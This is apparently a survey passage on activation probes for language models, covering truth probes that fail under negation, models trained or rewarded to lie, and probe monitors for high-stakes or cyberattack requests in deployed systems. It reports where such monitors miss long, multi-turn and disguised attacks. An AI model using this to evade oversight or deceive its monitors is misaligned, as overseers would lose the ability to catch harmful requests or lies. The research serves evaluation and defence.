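A probe can forecast a model's errors from a signal that doesn't cause them, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Changing that signal wouldn't change the errors. For example, an activation may show that a question is about an obscure musician. Models make more errors about obscure people, so the activation can predict errors whether or not the model uses that signal. The forecast only has to hold up on new questions and beat a text baseline, which would justify reading activations. The tool-call probe of Cheng and colleagues reduced mistakes by forcing or blocking calls, without changing any activation. However, an association the model doesn't depend on may disappear when the questions change.

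Saying that a model knows something claims more than that a probe can decode it, because a model can use what it knows. Marks and Tegmark's experiments support the stronger claim for simple statements in Llama 2. Shifting the model's activations along directions learned from statements about cities changed its verdicts on statements about Spanish words. The experiments don't rule out that these directions represent plausibility, or just a tendency to output "TRUE".

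A stronger test would check whether the intervention also changes answers that depend on the statement. One could shift the activations for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" towards true and then ask which currency a visitor to Chicago needs. If the direction represents truth, the answer should move towards Canadian dollars, and a random shift of the same size should have no such effect. If only the "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdict changes, the direction affects how the model labels statements but not what it treats as true.

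## How probes hold up on new kinds of input and in deployed systems

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same collection as its training data. A good score shows that the probe works on more inputs of that kind. Inputs in deployment may be longer, formatted differently or about unfamiliar subjects, a difference called distribution shift. Several features can separate the training labels equally well, and researchers can't tell from the training data which of them will still work when the inputs change.

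### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe on LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At layer 56 of 60, accuracy fell from 82.1 per cent on scientific facts to 37.3 per cent on their negated versions, where guessing would give about 50. A probe unaffected by negation would have scored about 18 per cent, so negation did change some of this probe's outputs. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 56.8 per cent.

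Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but isn't truth. They tested only layers 52, 56 and 60, because they expected a model to assess a statement's truth only after processing its meaning.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed poor generalization to the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for practical use.

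How well a probe handles new kinds of input also depends on its layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

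A small model shows how this reversal can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation contains t·g along one direction, which represents truth in general, and t·s·p along a perpendicular direction, which reverses under negation. In affirmative statements s is always 1, so training can't distinguish the two directions, and a difference-of-means probe uses both. Up to a constant factor, its score is

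score = t · (g² + s · p²)

For negated statements this is t · (g² − p²), which ranks them backwards whenever p is larger than g. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bao and colleagues read layers 12 and 13 of the Llama 3.1 8B models, so their choice of layer may have caused some of the failures they attribute to the model. Layer choice can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read late layers of an older model.

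Poulis and colleagues also found failures on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations contained usable information, but along a direction that wasn't learned from the easier examples.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

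A truth probe is most useful when the model's own answer is wrong and nobody can easily check it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In one addition task, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

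The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured success as

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − weak AUROC) / (strong AUROC − weak AUROC)

The weak value, 0.53, came from a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and the strong value, 0.87, from one trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best method, which compared the activations for a "true" and a "false" answer to each question, scored 0.79, closing about 75 per cent of the gap between those values. Ordinary logistic regression on activations at the end of the prompt closed 68 per cent.

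Early-layer probes gave little signal, and middle-layer probes usually tracked the correct answer, even in Bob's prompts. Late-layer probes sometimes followed Bob's wrong answer instead. A last-layer probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's, so the correct answer was still available there. The other late-layer probes went wrong because the direction they had learned stopped matching the truth when the name changed.

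Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95 per cent of the best layer's advantage over chance on ordinary validation data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. The result is a stronger argument for middle layers than a gain of a few points on familiar data, but it comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters and a single artificial cue.

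*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated the cause in a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't separate the true value from the answer the model should give, because the two are always the same. If the probe tracks the required answer, it ranks the true values backwards in conversations with rivals, where the two are always opposite.

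Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. In models with this last-layer failure, ally-trained probes from earlier layers could still score 1.000. The mixed training set was about twice as large, which may have helped. The secret value also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy. But the experiment shows that a truth probe scoring below chance isn't evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

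Training on both kinds of case requires examples of the behaviour to be detected, which are often scarce. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes detected lies that models had been prompted to tell, and worked better on more capable models. The probes' performance dropped sharply on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. A language model that read the written reasoning of these 13 models did better than the probes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

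### From synthetic conversations to real ones

When real examples are scarce, a language model can write a probe's training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write some conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences and others in which little was at stake. They removed examples that a bag-of-words classifier could recognise too easily. The probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

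The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, chatbot conversations and posts about mental health. Prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters scored about the same. Prompting Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B worked better, but running a separate language model takes roughly a million times as much computation as the probe. The last-token probe was consistently poor on these datasets, probably because the stakes of a conversation can depend on details anywhere in it. Probes that averaged over tokens or used learned weights did much better.

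The tests were easier than real monitoring in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual stakes, although people who checked the labels largely agreed with them. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations and balanced the numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model.

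Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. At that threshold, the probe would flag 43 of them, along with 999 that are not high-stakes, so only about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second check, but not if it interrupts the user.

Some errors came from individual words. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". The probe also did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, and the researchers don't know why.

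Labelled examples from the deployment setting helped considerably. Just 32 improved the probe's average AUROC, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Keeping the synthetic data still helped with 256 real examples.

### Million-token prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues did the most detailed study of probes for a deployed system, aiming to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on activations from the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so they also tested the probes on prompts close to that limit. These long prompts were mostly source code, and some contained a harmful request.

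A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of these attacks. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still −0.9998. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scores a prompt as

score = Σ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ determines its weight. The full version adds up several such scores, called heads. Suppose aⱼ is 8 for 20 harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. The harmful tokens get 98 per cent of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 6 per cent in a prompt of 900,000, because the small weights of the other tokens add up. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no alarms on ordinary long prompts and missed 88 per cent of the attacks, although they attribute its problem on long inputs to too many alarms.

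Using only the highest-scoring token solves the dilution problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, the risk of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent for a 1,000-token prompt and 59 per cent for a 900,000-token prompt. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. A short harmful passage then stands out, but a single odd token matters less.

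The table gives error rates in per cent. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score, and here it tried about 2,500 probe designs.

| Detector | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Missed attacks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
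| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Highest token | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Best ten-token window (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Changing only the pooling reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88 to 3 per cent. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The AlphaEvolve result is weaker evidence of transfer from short prompts to long ones, because the search used some long prompts to compare designs.

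Pooling didn't solve the other shifts. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several messages. The training data contained just 41 such examples. Every method in the table remains weak against deliberately disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues don't expect better pooling to fix this.

Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. But the error rates come from test collections, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes are right on live traffic.

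### Consulting a language model when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that combines a probe with a language model. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The cascade had the lowest error when it sent about 8 per cent of inputs to Flash, and it did better than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the share at this same setting as about 3 per cent, which would mean the cascade needs much less compute still.

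The size of the improvement is uncertain because Kramár and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the test data and the error bars overlap widely. Their overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks, but calculating it from the published weights and error rates doesn't give the overall scores they report. The share of inputs that need a second opinion depends on the traffic and would probably be lower where almost every prompt is clearly harmless.

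McKenzie and colleagues found similar savings with a different rule. They ran a language model only on the conversations closest to the probe's median score, then averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, running the model on 40 per cent of the conversations in this way worked as well as running it on all of them without the probe.

A cascade passes an input to the language model only when the probe's score is uncertain, so it can't correct the probe's other errors. The averaging probe gives a long attack almost the same low score as harmless code, so the attack would never reach the language model.

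Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations for training when a probe reads only one layer. Researchers can then try many probe designs without running the language model again. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. That is enough space for activations for about 25 million tokens from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

### One model, one template, one layer

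A probe's weights are meaningful only in the activation space they were fitted to. The rotation described in the first section would leave a model's output unchanged, but an existing probe would stop working unless its weights were rotated too. Two models trained separately won't necessarily use the same directions, and their activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. Layers of one model share a residual stream, but Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions differed greatly between early and late layers.

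Changing the prompt template can have little effect on a probe or make it much less reliable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes trained on plain text still worked on the same kind of statement in a chat template, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B. Poulis and colleagues made a larger change, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the best probe direction became almost perpendicular to the old one, and the old probes did much worse at some layers. Formatting alone may therefore matter less than an instruction that gives the model a different task.

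A new template can also make a probe's threshold unsuitable without changing its AUROC. If the template adds the same vector c to every activation, every score from a linear probe with weights w moves by w · c, and the old threshold may flag everything or nothing. A sample of harmless inputs in the new format is enough to reset the threshold to a fixed false-alarm rate.

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so an existing probe may still work afterwards, but this has to be tested. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning lowered probes' average AUROC on new domains to 0.376, although the training had not targeted the probes. The result varied widely among the four models. The type of fine-tuning can affect even a newly fitted probe. In the Alice and Bob experiments, logistic regression recovered 68 per cent of the gap after LoRA, which trains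 a small set of added weights, and 63 per cent after fine-tuning all the weights.

A new release built from a different base model requires a new probe. The developer has to run the training texts through the new model, choose a layer, fit the weights, set the threshold and repeat the tests. Activations stored from the old model can't be reused for this, so the developer needs to keep the texts themselves. Labels that describe the text can stay the same, but labels that describe the model's behaviour have to come from new runs. The developer could instead keep the old model to read the text and supply activations to the probe, as He and Jiralerspong did in their cross-model forecasts, but running a second model uses up most of the computation that a probe saves.

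Refitting a probe can also change its scores when the model has not changed. Jayabahu tested an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. A probe refitted on conversations with allies for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. After fine-tuning, a developer should test the old and new probes on the same examples before concluding that the model's representation has changed.

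### Checks before relying on a probe

Testing a probe on new input starts with how the data is split. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie-detection probes for four models, one probe per model. The data contained about 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 conversations about each. All conversations about a given statement went into the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering the statement. The study also tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from training.

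The next step is to compare the probe with text baselines on examples whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that classify the capabilities a request requires along three dimensions. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified all three correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 83 to 86 per cent for the text baselines. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the baselines' to between 36 and 39 per cent. The probe's advantage grew, but a user who had seen only the ordinary test would have expected far fewer errors.

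The test set should also separate the property being probed from whatever usually accompanies it. For a truth probe, it should include negated statements and cases where the model has a reason to answer falsely. For a monitor that detects harmful requests, it should include harmless requests on the same subjects.

The threshold needs its own test, on inputs that match actual use in length, format and subject. A small sample can't confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a probe flags none of 300 harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. Results should also be reported separately for each kind of input, since an average over mostly short prompts could have hidden the failure on long ones in Gemini.

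Once the probe is running, someone should regularly review a random sample of the inputs it did not flag. Reviewing only the flagged inputs reveals false alarms but not missed cases. If missed cases are rare, a stronger language model can screen a larger sample and pass suspicious inputs to a person.
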